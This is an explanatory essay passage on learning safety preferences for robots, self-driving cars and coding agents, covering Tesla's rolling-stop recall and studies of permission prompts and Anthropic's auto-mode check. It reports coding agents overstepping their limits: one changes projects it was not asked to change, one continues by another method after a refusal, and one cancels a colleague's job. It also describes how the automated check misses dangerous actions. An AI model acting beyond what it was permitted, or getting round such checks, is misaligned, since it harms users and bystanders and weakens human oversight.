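With equal weights, trip B ranks highest. If the passenger prefers A, the program can reproduce her choice by lowering the weight on distance, which makes distance more likely to be the smallest margin, the one that determines the score. Trip C breaks the speed limit, so its score is negative under any positive weights and it always ranks below the other two. If the program added up the margins instead, C would rank first with a total of 9.5, because its large distance from the crossing would outweigh the speeding.

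A full stop requires the car's speed to be exactly zero. Even a perfect stop meets this condition with no margin, so all legal stops would score zero and the program could not rank them. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace the speed condition with an indicator that is plus infinity when the car is at rest and minus infinity when it is moving. A car that only slows down then scores minus infinity, and the program can use the rest of the rule to rank the cars that stop.

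The program learns from pairs of trips by looking for weights that give the preferred trip the higher score. Only the relative size of the weights matters, so it can restrict its search to weights between 0 and 1. The simplest version draws 1,000 sets of weights at random and keeps the set that reproduces the most choices.

If a passenger prefers a rolling stop to a full one, no set of weights can reproduce her answer. The program leaves that answer unexplained and fits as many of the others as it can. The factory-robot program would have lowered its estimate of how much she cares about the rule, but here the rule stays the same however often she repeats her answer.

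### A pilot study with legal trips only

The pilot study had eight participants for each of its two scenarios. Each person compared 50 pairs of simulated trips. All the trips were legal, and the two in each pair differed enough for a viewer to notice. The program learned from 35 of each person's comparisons and predicted their choices in the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits.

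The researchers compared their method with two standard ones. The Bradley–Terry model applies the noisily rational formula to a choice between two options, and a support vector machine is a general-purpose classifier. In a separate test, the researchers applied what each method had learned from one stop-sign participant to 100 pairs of trips, each pairing a trip that followed the rule with one that broke it.

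| Method | Stop-sign choices predicted | Crossing choices predicted | Legal trip ranked above illegal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

The methods predicted people's choices about equally well, so fixing the rules reduced accuracy little, if at all. But nobody in the study saw an illegal trip, so we can't tell from the results how many passengers would have wanted one. Fifty pairs were also a lot to ask of people, and Karagulle and colleagues plan to use fewer, more informative questions.

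The score of 100 percent follows from the mathematics and would be the same for any participant. The other methods did worse than chance, but they had learned only from legal trips. After the researchers added fifty mixed pairs to the training data, Bradley–Terry ranked the legal trip higher in 87 percent of new pairs, and the support vector machine did so in all of them. A designer could also make either method score 100 percent by discarding illegal trips before ranking, but the study does not include this simple alternative.

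Another advantage of temporal logic over such a filter is that a design program can use the weighted formula to generate new trips, while a filter can only choose from a list. Karagulle and colleagues leave trip generation to future work.

The guarantee applies only if at least one trip is legal. If every trip breaks the rule, the formula still ranks them, using weights the program learned only from legal trips. The engineers must then decide separately whether the car may take the highest-ranked illegal trip or has to stop.

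### Tuning how strictly a robot avoids obstacles

Even when a robot must not hit anything, someone has to decide how much room it should leave for error. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2022) used a user's preferences to choose this margin for a four-legged walking robot.

The robot has a safety filter, which changes its steering commands as little as possible to keep it away from obstacles. The filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. In its simplest form, the filter requires

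rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

If h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 2, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. Raising α to 5 increases the limit at 10 centimetres to 0.5 metres per second. Three more parameters make the filter stricter, to allow for errors in the cameras and for legs that do not follow commands exactly.

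If these allowances cover the worst case, a proof guarantees that the robot stays within a known distance of the safe region. In simulation, however, the worst-case setting made the robot so cautious that it failed to progress towards its goal. Cosner and colleagues therefore had a user watch the robot try three new settings in each round, say which she preferred and label each one safe or unsafe. The program avoided settings that it expected her to label unsafe, but it could not be certain of avoiding them all. After 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, the robot walked between the obstacles to the user's satisfaction.

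Cosner and colleagues call this "safety-aware" learning because it treats an unsafe setting as undesirable, whereas a "safety-critical" method would treat it as catastrophic and never try it. They report minor safety violations in the simulation. Such violations seem acceptable when a robot walking no faster than 0.3 metres per second might brush against an obstacle in a laboratory, but they would be harder to defend if the obstacles were people.

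*POLAR* (2022), which presents a software toolbox for preference learning, describes the experiment as finding settings that people prefer "while still preserving safety guarantees". The original paper concludes that the method relaxes the robust safety requirements, and the numbers support this. One of the allowances had an estimated worst-case value of 0.485, but the program searched only values up to 0.05. None of the settings it could offer met the worst-case condition, so even a very cautious user could not have chosen the full guarantee. The experiment kept the definition of a collision fixed and let users' preferences determine how strictly it was enforced.

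### Learning an unknown limit from corrections

In other cases the designers don't know where the limit is. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that serves food in a restaurant. Some diners are comfortable when it comes within a foot or two, and others want it to stay further away. In their method, a person watches the robot and corrects it with signals such as "left" or "right". The program uses only the direction of a correction, so the person doesn't have to judge how far the robot should move.

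Suppose the program starts with a range of 0 to 2 metres for a diner's minimum distance. It estimates 1 metre and plans to pass her at 1.2 metres, because its planner adds a buffer. If she signals "further away", the program rules out limits below 1 metre. It also rules out limits above 1.2 metres, because the method assumes that people correct a robot while it is still within their limit and press an emergency stop once it has gone beyond it. Only limits between 1 and 1.2 metres remain. If she signals "closer" instead, only limits below 1 metre remain.

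Real limits usually depend on more than one quantity. Xie and colleagues represent them as a weighted sum of several features, such as position and speed, with unknown weights. Each correction then makes flat cuts in the set of possible weights, much as each answer does in the factory-robot work. The program's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. One of the cuts always passes through the current guess, so a central guess ensures that every correction removes a substantial part of the remaining set, at least half with two unknown weights and at least a fifth with five.

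In simulations with a pendulum and two unknown weights, the program needed about 12 corrections on average. A competing method, which used the strength of each correction as well as its direction, needed about 240. For a simulated robot arm with five unknown weights and a more complicated boundary, the program needed 25 to 30 corrections.

The program can also detect when its initial range of limits does not include the right one. In that case, its guesses drift towards the edge of the range, and it reports a failure.

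Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people at Arizona State University, who used a keyboard to correct robots in two computer games. In one game they taught a drone to fly through a gate, and in the other a robot arm to reach through a narrow slot. The researchers also tried the method on a real arm that poured water while moving. They report that the robots learned the limits from tens of corrections. This is good evidence that people can teach a robot a boundary they can see. But a gate is in the same place for every player, so the games do not show how well the method learns a personal limit with no visible edge, such as the diner's.

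The assumption about timing is also risky. If the diner's limit is 1.5 metres but she reacts late and signals "further away" when the robot is 1.2 metres from her, the program rules out every limit above 1.2 metres. The robot then comes too close, and later corrections cannot restore the discarded limits.

### Why comparisons understate rare, severe harms

A person can also teach a limit by comparing recordings of the robot, without intervening while it moves. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the usual way of learning from such comparisons makes dangerous behaviour look safer than it is. Their controller learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, for instance by reaching targets, while keeping its average penalty for safety violations below a limit. It is not given the penalties or the limit,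 so it has to infer them from judgments of which of two runs is safer and from labels marking each run as safe or unsafe.

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, here with θ set to 1 and the negative of a run's learned cost as its reward. It is designed to rank runs correctly, but whether the average cost stays within a limit depends on how bad each run is. This matters because accidents tend to cluster. A robot that hits one obstacle is often still in a dangerous position and hits more, so a few runs have enormous costs while most have small ones.

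Suppose the average cost must not exceed 5. Nine runs out of ten have a cost of 1, and the tenth, in which one collision leads to many others, has a cost of 101. The true average is 11, more than twice the limit. Now suppose the program has learned a cost of 1 for the ordinary runs and 7 for the disastrous one. The model then predicts that people will judge an ordinary run to be safer 99.8 percent of the time. Raising the 7 to 101 would hardly improve this prediction, so training would do little to raise it. But the average of the learned costs is only 1.6, so the controller is wrongly classified as well within the limit.

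Li and colleagues change how the program learns from the unsafe label. The program places the limit at a learned cost of zero, and the standard model gives a run a higher probability of being unsafe than safe once its cost exceeds zero. In the new version, the cost has to exceed a positive amount δ, and the researchers call the range between zero and δ a dead zone. For a run with a learned cost of 1, the standard model gives a 73 percent probability of being unsafe, which falls to 50 percent when δ is 1. If a person has labelled the run unsafe, the lower probability is a larger error, so training pushes the cost up nearly twice as hard. Safe runs get no such push, so the average cost rises.

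Li and colleagues prove that the change raises the learned cost of every unsafe run, and describe the result as a heavier tail. They do not prove that the change raises the cost of a catastrophe by more than the cost of a minor violation, which the example above would require. The evidence that the learned costs resemble the true ones is experimental. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the new method's costs were closer to the true costs than Bradley–Terry's in all three navigation tasks. When the robot had to reach a goal, for instance, the distance was 16.8 for the new method and 42.7 for Bradley–Terry.

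The method also rewards the program for spreading out its cost estimates, because the controller learns little if the estimates are all about the same. While the controller is learning, the method collects more labels and adjusts δ until the share of runs the program classifies as unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe.

The table shows the average cost of violations in the navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets. For comparison, it includes a controller that was given the true costs and limit.

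| Task | Limit on average cost | True costs known | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

Bradley–Terry exceeded the limits by 20 to 35 percent, while the new method stayed within them. The new method's reward was only slightly lower than Bradley–Terry's in two of the tasks, but about a fifth lower in the object-pushing task. In three other tasks, simulated robots had to run or walk without exceeding a speed limit. Bradley–Terry exceeded the limit on average cost in two of them, but in the third it stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the new method. The new method also stayed within the limits in two simulated driving tasks, where Bradley–Terry did not.

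A dead zone with a δ of 0.1 made little difference, and a δ of 2 made the controller too cautious. Li and colleagues also tried tightening the limit for Bradley–Terry instead, which reduced violations but lowered reward more than the dead zone did. It would also be hard to know how much to tighten a limit that nobody has stated as a number.

In the robot and driving tasks, a computer, not a person, made the comparisons from the true costs, without errors. It answered up to 20,000 questions for each method, compared with at most 20 per person in the Waterloo study. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes error-free feedback. They used human judgments only in a preliminary experiment with a small language model. Another language model judged the results for harmlessness, and the new method won 82.1 percent of comparisons, compared with 76.5 percent for an existing method.

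The method also requires people to judge safety separately from everything else. A supervisor who approves a shortcut through a closed area has considered the time saved as well as the rule. If the program treated her approval as a safety judgment, it would learn that driving through the area is safer than going around it.

### Limits on the average and limits on each trip

In the goal task, each collision adds 1 to the cost, so a limit of 20 allows the robot an average of 20 collisions per 1,000-step run. No amount of reward can justify a higher average, whereas with a summed cost the controller could trade safety for speed without limit. But safe runs can make up for dangerous ones. Nine runs without a collision and one with 150 average 15 collisions per run, which is within the limit.

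A supervisor who closes an area because people work there probably doesn't want nine careful trips to make up for one trip through it. The temporal-logic score suits her better, because it applies to every trip and depends on the worst moment. A limit on the average is more useful for harms that nobody can rule out, such as a collision after a sensor fails. Even then, the average should fully reflect how severe an accident is, the problem that Li and colleagues set out to solve.

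They allow more collisions in harder tasks because a strict limit can make a hard task impossible, while a loose one makes an easy task uninformative. When they set the limit at 20 for every task, the reward for pushing an object fell from 4.8 to 1.8, even for the controller that knew the true costs. Adjusting the limits to the task's difficulty is reasonable for comparing programs, but in a factory it would mean that workers have to accept more collisions because the robot's job is harder.

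### Personal limits and mistaken ones

*User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2022) argues that safety limits should differ between people. Industry standards are meant to prevent injuries, but a robot that meets them can still frighten the person beside it. Cautious users may refuse to work with a robot they find risky, and bolder users may give up on one they find too slow.

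Prabhakar and Billard propose a personal safety filter that works alongside the standard ones. Users would label examples of the robot's behaviour as safe or unsafe, and change the labels as they gain experience. For example, a user might at first consider it unsafe for a robot to toss her objects quickly, but later accept it. Their position paper includes no experiments, so whether such filters would make people more willing to use robots remains untested.

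Personalising a filter is fairly safe if it only adds to the standard protection, because a user who relaxes it completely still has the protection everyone else has.

It is harder to tell whether a user has relaxed her filter for a good reason. She may have learned how reliably the robot throws, or she may just have been lucky so far, like many operators of unguarded machines. The person who sets the filter may also not be the one in danger. A passenger who likes fast driving cannot accept risk on the pedestrians' behalf, so the standard limits have to protect them whatever she prefers. A user has a stronger claim to relax the limits when only her own health is at stake.

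The main objection to fixed limits is that the people who set them can be wrong, like the student whose rules unintentionally blocked a warehouse robot's route. Experts can also set limits that prevent a robot from doing its job, as the walking robot's worst-case setting did. A program that can break any rule at a penalty would at least have found a way to proceed.

Learning within fixed limits can also hide such mistakes. When a passenger prefers an illegal trip, the program for self-driving cars leaves that choice unexplained, although it may be evidence about the rule. If many passengers reject the legal option at one junction, they may just be impatient, or the rule may not suit the junction. The program could count these choices and report them to whoever is responsible for the rule, without letting the car act on them in the meantime.

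A robot that finds no permitted route could likewise stop and ask someone with the authority to make an exception. A safety manager might check that the closed area is empty and open it for a single delivery. The delivery would be late, and this wouldn't work for mandatory rules that allow no exceptions. But the program would have no reason to treat the manager's decision as a sign that anyone cares less about the rule, and the robot would take a detour once one was available again.

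## Tesla's rolling stops and coding agents' permission prompts

Some products let users make standing exceptions to a safety rule, unlike a safety manager who opens a closed area for one delivery. Tesla once offered drivers a setting that let the car roll slowly through certain stop signs. Makers of AI coding agents let developers approve whole classes of action before the agent attempts them. Both features let users give up a safeguard to save time.

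### Seven conditions for not stopping

Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving (Beta), drives the car while a person supervises. In October 2020 an update added a function called "rolling stop". Tesla later described it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car would enter a junction without first stopping only if all of these conditions held:

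1. The function was enabled in the software's profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

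The last five conditions limit the waiver to situations where harm seems unlikely. The Waterloo factory software couldn't do this because it had no information about whether anyone was in a closed area. But Tesla's conditions depend on what the car detects, so it would not stop for a cyclist its cameras miss.

Rolling stops saved little time. If a car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, stopping from 5.6 mph takes about 1.25 seconds longer than rolling on, plus any time the car stands still. By the factory-robot formula, a driver who enabled the function values a full stop at no more than a few seconds. This inference is shaky because she may have wanted a smoother ride or fewer impatient drivers behind her. She also made the choice only once, in a menu, and the car applied it at every qualifying junction.

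The recall covered 53,822 cars with the software, but Tesla didn't state in its filing how many drivers had enabled the function, so the figure can't be used to tell how many accepted rolling stops to save time. Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on the recall on 20 January. It acknowledged that entering a junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of a collision, and reported no known crashes, injuries or deaths. The absence of known crashes is only weak reassurance, because Tesla didn't report in the filing how often cars had rolled through junctions.

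The filing calls the recall decision voluntary, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as "proactively issued". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Even if Musk was right about the danger, drivers had no authority to waive the rule. Motor Authority, a car news site, pointed out that failing to stop completely violates the law in most states. Rolling stops would have remained illegal there even if an eighth condition had made them safer. Tesla had let drivers treat a legal requirement as a soft constraint. To fix this, it disabled the function on every affected car through a software update, beginning in early February 2022.

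### Faster profiles and slower investigations

Tesla's software continued to have trouble with traffic rules after the rolling-stop function was removed. In January 2023 the regulator told Tesla of potential concerns about the software in four kinds of road environment and asked for a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). The recall covered 362,758 cars. Unlike the rolling stop, which had been a feature, these problems were software defects. They included that the cars might not come to a complete stop and did not always follow speed limits, according to Fortune (2023).

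On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars with the software engaged, including driving through red lights. The investigation began with 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that 2,882,566 cars had the software. Tesla released a faster driving profile called "Mad Max" a week after the investigation opened, so the 58 reports are not evidence about it. Drivers reported on social media that cars using the profile routinely exceeded speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025).

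A driver who selects such a profile accepts less than one who enabled the rolling stop. The trade site EVMagz reported that Tesla had reposted a message promising faster acceleration and lane changes "through traffic at an incredible pace". A driver attracted by that promise might want quick lane changes but still want the car to obey the speed limit. The profile bundles several behaviors, like a factory route that breaks two rules at once, so choosing it doesn't reveal which of them the driver wanted.

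The investigation has moved slowly. In December 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it would assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla asked for more time, explaining in January that employees still had to check 8,313 records by hand. It got an extension to 23 February for part of its answer (NHTSA, 2026).

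In March 2026 the agency escalated a different investigation, into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that this investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles, and that Tesla still faced the separate inquiry into red lights. The escalation is therefore not evidence of whether the regulator has found the faster profiles unlawful or unsafe.

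In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition which claims that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). The headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) overstates the agency's progress, since it reviews a petition before deciding whether to investigate. If the claim is true, it would be hard to describe the speeding as a trade-off anyone accepted, because neither the passengers who order the taxis nor the children crossing the road have agreed to it.

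### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and act on the developer's computer. Before it runs a command, changes a file or connects to an outside service, it may ask for permission. The developer can answer each time or approve a kind of action in advance.

Anthropic has published two figures for how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93 percent, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so the figures are not good evidence of a trend.

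A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every prompt closely will approve 97 of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of caution.

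An experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

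Testers in an artificial environment had little to lose, so they may have approved commands they would refuse on their own machines. The decline over the session looks like fatigue or habit, but part of it could come from differences between people, if those who clicked through quickly also reached more prompts. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automated check.

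Still, the numbers show roughly how little a program can learn from an approval. Suppose the program starts with a 50 percent probability that a command is acceptable rather than dangerous, and assume that users approve 97 percent of acceptable commands and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones. An approval then raises the probability that the command is acceptable to only 53 percent, while a refusal raises the probability that it is dangerous to 82 percent. The two rates come from different groups, so this is only an illustration, but the imbalance is similar to the one in the soldier game, where following advice revealed much less than rejecting it.

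Many prompts also give people too little information for meaningful consent. Most agents in commercial use show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A developer may recognise the command without knowing what it will do to her files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Like the German inspectors' sample of defeated machine guards, these reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approvals cause harm. They do show that automatic approval and uninformative prompts have consequences outside experiments.

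### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Independent surveys find similar habits, though they rely on developers' self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described approving without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

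Concern about security doesn't seem to prevent developers from approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, which was not a significant difference. A developer may therefore review the finished code carefully but approve the commands that produced it without close review.

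Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent approved without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and tire of more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that knowing about risks makes people careless. Many of the people who approve quickly report being worried, so a program can't infer from a quick approval that someone is indifferent to a danger.

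Some boundaries are firmer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never give it full administrative control of the machine. These are stated preferences for hard constraints. In the other survey, 21 percent of developers often approved reading secrets or other sensitive files without close review. This was the lowest share for any of the seven types, so behaviour partly follows the stated boundary, but a fifth is a lot for something most people in a similar survey ruled out completely.

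### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic has also analysed millions of interactions with its agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal website with notes on the study, use of automatic approval rises from about 20 percent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 percent among those with 750 or more, while the rate of interruptions rises from 5 to about 9 percent.

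Experienced users may have learned to watch the work as a whole and stop it when something looks wrong. A developer who no longer approves each command may still supervise the agent just as closely, and a program that recorded only her approvals would miss that. However, an agent that asks less often also gets further before anyone can object, which by itself could produce more interruptions. People who dislike working with the agent probably quit using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

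By default, Claude Code originally required manual approval for each action. Anthropic cautions, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that part of the rise may reflect users configuring the product to suit a preference for more independence. In that case, experience gave them time to find the setting without changing their preference.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Writing a rule in advance might give better evidence of what a person wants than clicking through prompts, because she can think about it before any work is waiting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading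 private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

One group had to approve or refuse each action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved unrequested actions when prompted.

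| Unrequested action | Approving every action | Model screens first | Own rule set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The users who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

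The last column exaggerates the difference, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompt. For private messages, 10 of the 35 rule-writers had forbidden access and two had allowed it outright. Among all 35, the assistant read the messages for 19, or 54 percent, still more than in the other groups. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since this group saw about 11 prompts on average and the first group saw 18. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, and she recruited some of the rule-writers later, outside the original random assignment.

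Approving an unrequested action is also not necessarily a mistake, since a user may be glad that the assistant thought of travel insurance. Yan therefore asked participants beforehand how they would want the assistant to handle some of the actions. In the group that approved every action, outcomes matched these answers about 75 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, participants' stated preferences differed from the choices they made a few minutes later, with no real money or messages at stake. The mismatch does not show which was closer to what the person wanted.

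### What has replaced constant prompting

Many developers had stopped answering prompts one by one before the companies changed their products. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

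One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where the agent can work freely because it can't reach anything else. This resembles the fixed limits described in the last section. Salerno and colleagues found that 82 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a sandbox. But a sandbox takes effort to set up, and Anthropic notes that any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

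Anthropic's main replacement is "auto mode", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check. For most other actions, a fast filter first flags anything that looks dangerous, and the model then reasons about flagged actions more carefully. If the model blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user.

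In August 2026 auto mode became the default for new sessions of Claude Code on several subscription plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. In the experiment with paid testers, people caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different work.

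Anthropic was more guarded in the earlier post. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17 percent, or about nine. Anthropic also concedes there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The later post doesn't contradict this, because it compares auto mode with typical users, who are less careful. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

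Automatic checking removes many of the routine approvals a program might have learned from. It also makes usage figures harder to interpret. Before August 2026, Claude Code users had to opt out of manual approval, so opting out was some evidence of a preference. Someone who uses auto mode now may have only accepted the default.

### Whose risk and whose rule

A driver who enabled rolling stops also put pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars at risk. Stop signs exist largely to protect these people, who hadn't agreed to the risk and usually couldn't know that the approaching car might not stop. The driver's willingness to take the risk therefore doesn't justify exposing them to it.

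With a coding agent, the answer depends on what the agent can reach. A developer who lets it reorganise files on her own computer, with a backup, mostly risks losing her own time. If it can reach a system that customers or patients depend on, the risk also falls on people who never see the permission prompt. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 49 percent worked with sensitive data, 38 percent with systems in live use, and 32 percent in settings where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, developers in this last group gave approval without close review more often than the others did.

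Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague. The user can approve cancelling her own job, but she can't consent on the colleague's behalf.

Authority over a coding agent, unlike authority over a stop sign, is divided among several parties. The developer may set the rules for her own files, while her employer decides what happens to company systems, and the law may restrict what either of them does with customers' data. Auto mode reflects part of this division. Administrators can choose the default for everyone in an organisation and add rules that the automated check must enforce even when a user asks for an exception. For the agent, these added rules are hard constraints. The software can't determine whether the employer was entitled to relax the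 remaining rules.

A user who gives an agent access to something also isn't permitting every possible use of it. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too, while staying within its technical limits. A refusal can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent continued by a different method, so the interviewee was unsure whether it still respected the boundary. A record of the click alone doesn't show whether a user who says no is rejecting one command or the whole approach.

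### Learning that nobody has documented

Tesla's recall filing describes the rolling stop as a function that drivers had to enable in the settings. It doesn't describe the software learning a driver's preferences from that choice, or driving less cautiously at other junctions because of it. Tesla may have used such data elsewhere, but the filing gives no reason to assume so.

Anthropic doesn't describe auto mode as learning from an individual user's approvals either. The check follows fixed instructions, to which an organisation or user can add explicit rules. A user who tells the agent not to ask again is adding such a rule, so the software doesn't have to infer one. Refusals have influenced the design indirectly, because engineers tuned the first filter using the 52 test cases, which include actions that Anthropic employees had denied. Some customers also allow the company to use their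 data for training, but Anthropic doesn't state in either post that their answers to permission prompts train the check.

Earlier approvals in a session can still mislead the check. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Sometimes the user had made a vague request that didn't cover the action. Sometimes she had approved something similar before, and the check let a dangerous action through because it treated her acceptance of one violation as consent to the next.

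One research prototype deliberately learns from such choices. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hedwig*, argue that existing coding agents don't directly use developers' observed interactions to decide when to ask. Their agent uses approvals, refusals and corrections to update a statistical model that predicts whether the next action needs a check-in. If a developer approves five changes to a minor file, the agent becomes less likely to ask about that file, and three refusals elsewhere make it more cautious there. Hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder, are kept outside the learned model, and the software enforces them regardless of past approvals.

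Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks, using invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. Hedwig checked in six times with the cautious developer, covering all four actions that another language model had judged to need a check-in. It also checked in four times with the permissive developer, though none was needed. These results show that the mechanism responds to different histories, but the histories didn't include approvals that real developers gave when tired or hurried.

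In the test, when a developer's history showed an approval rate of at least 90 percent, Hedwig inferred that she preferred fewer check-ins. The average approval rate in Claude Code is 93 or 97 percent, so a similar threshold there could classify many users as wanting less oversight, including those who had stopped reading the prompts. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure and should not by itself count as a wish to automate the decision. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help distinguish a preference for fewer check-ins from fatigue or pressure. A more direct check would be to ask her, when she has no deadline, whether she wants the agent to stop asking about that kind of action.
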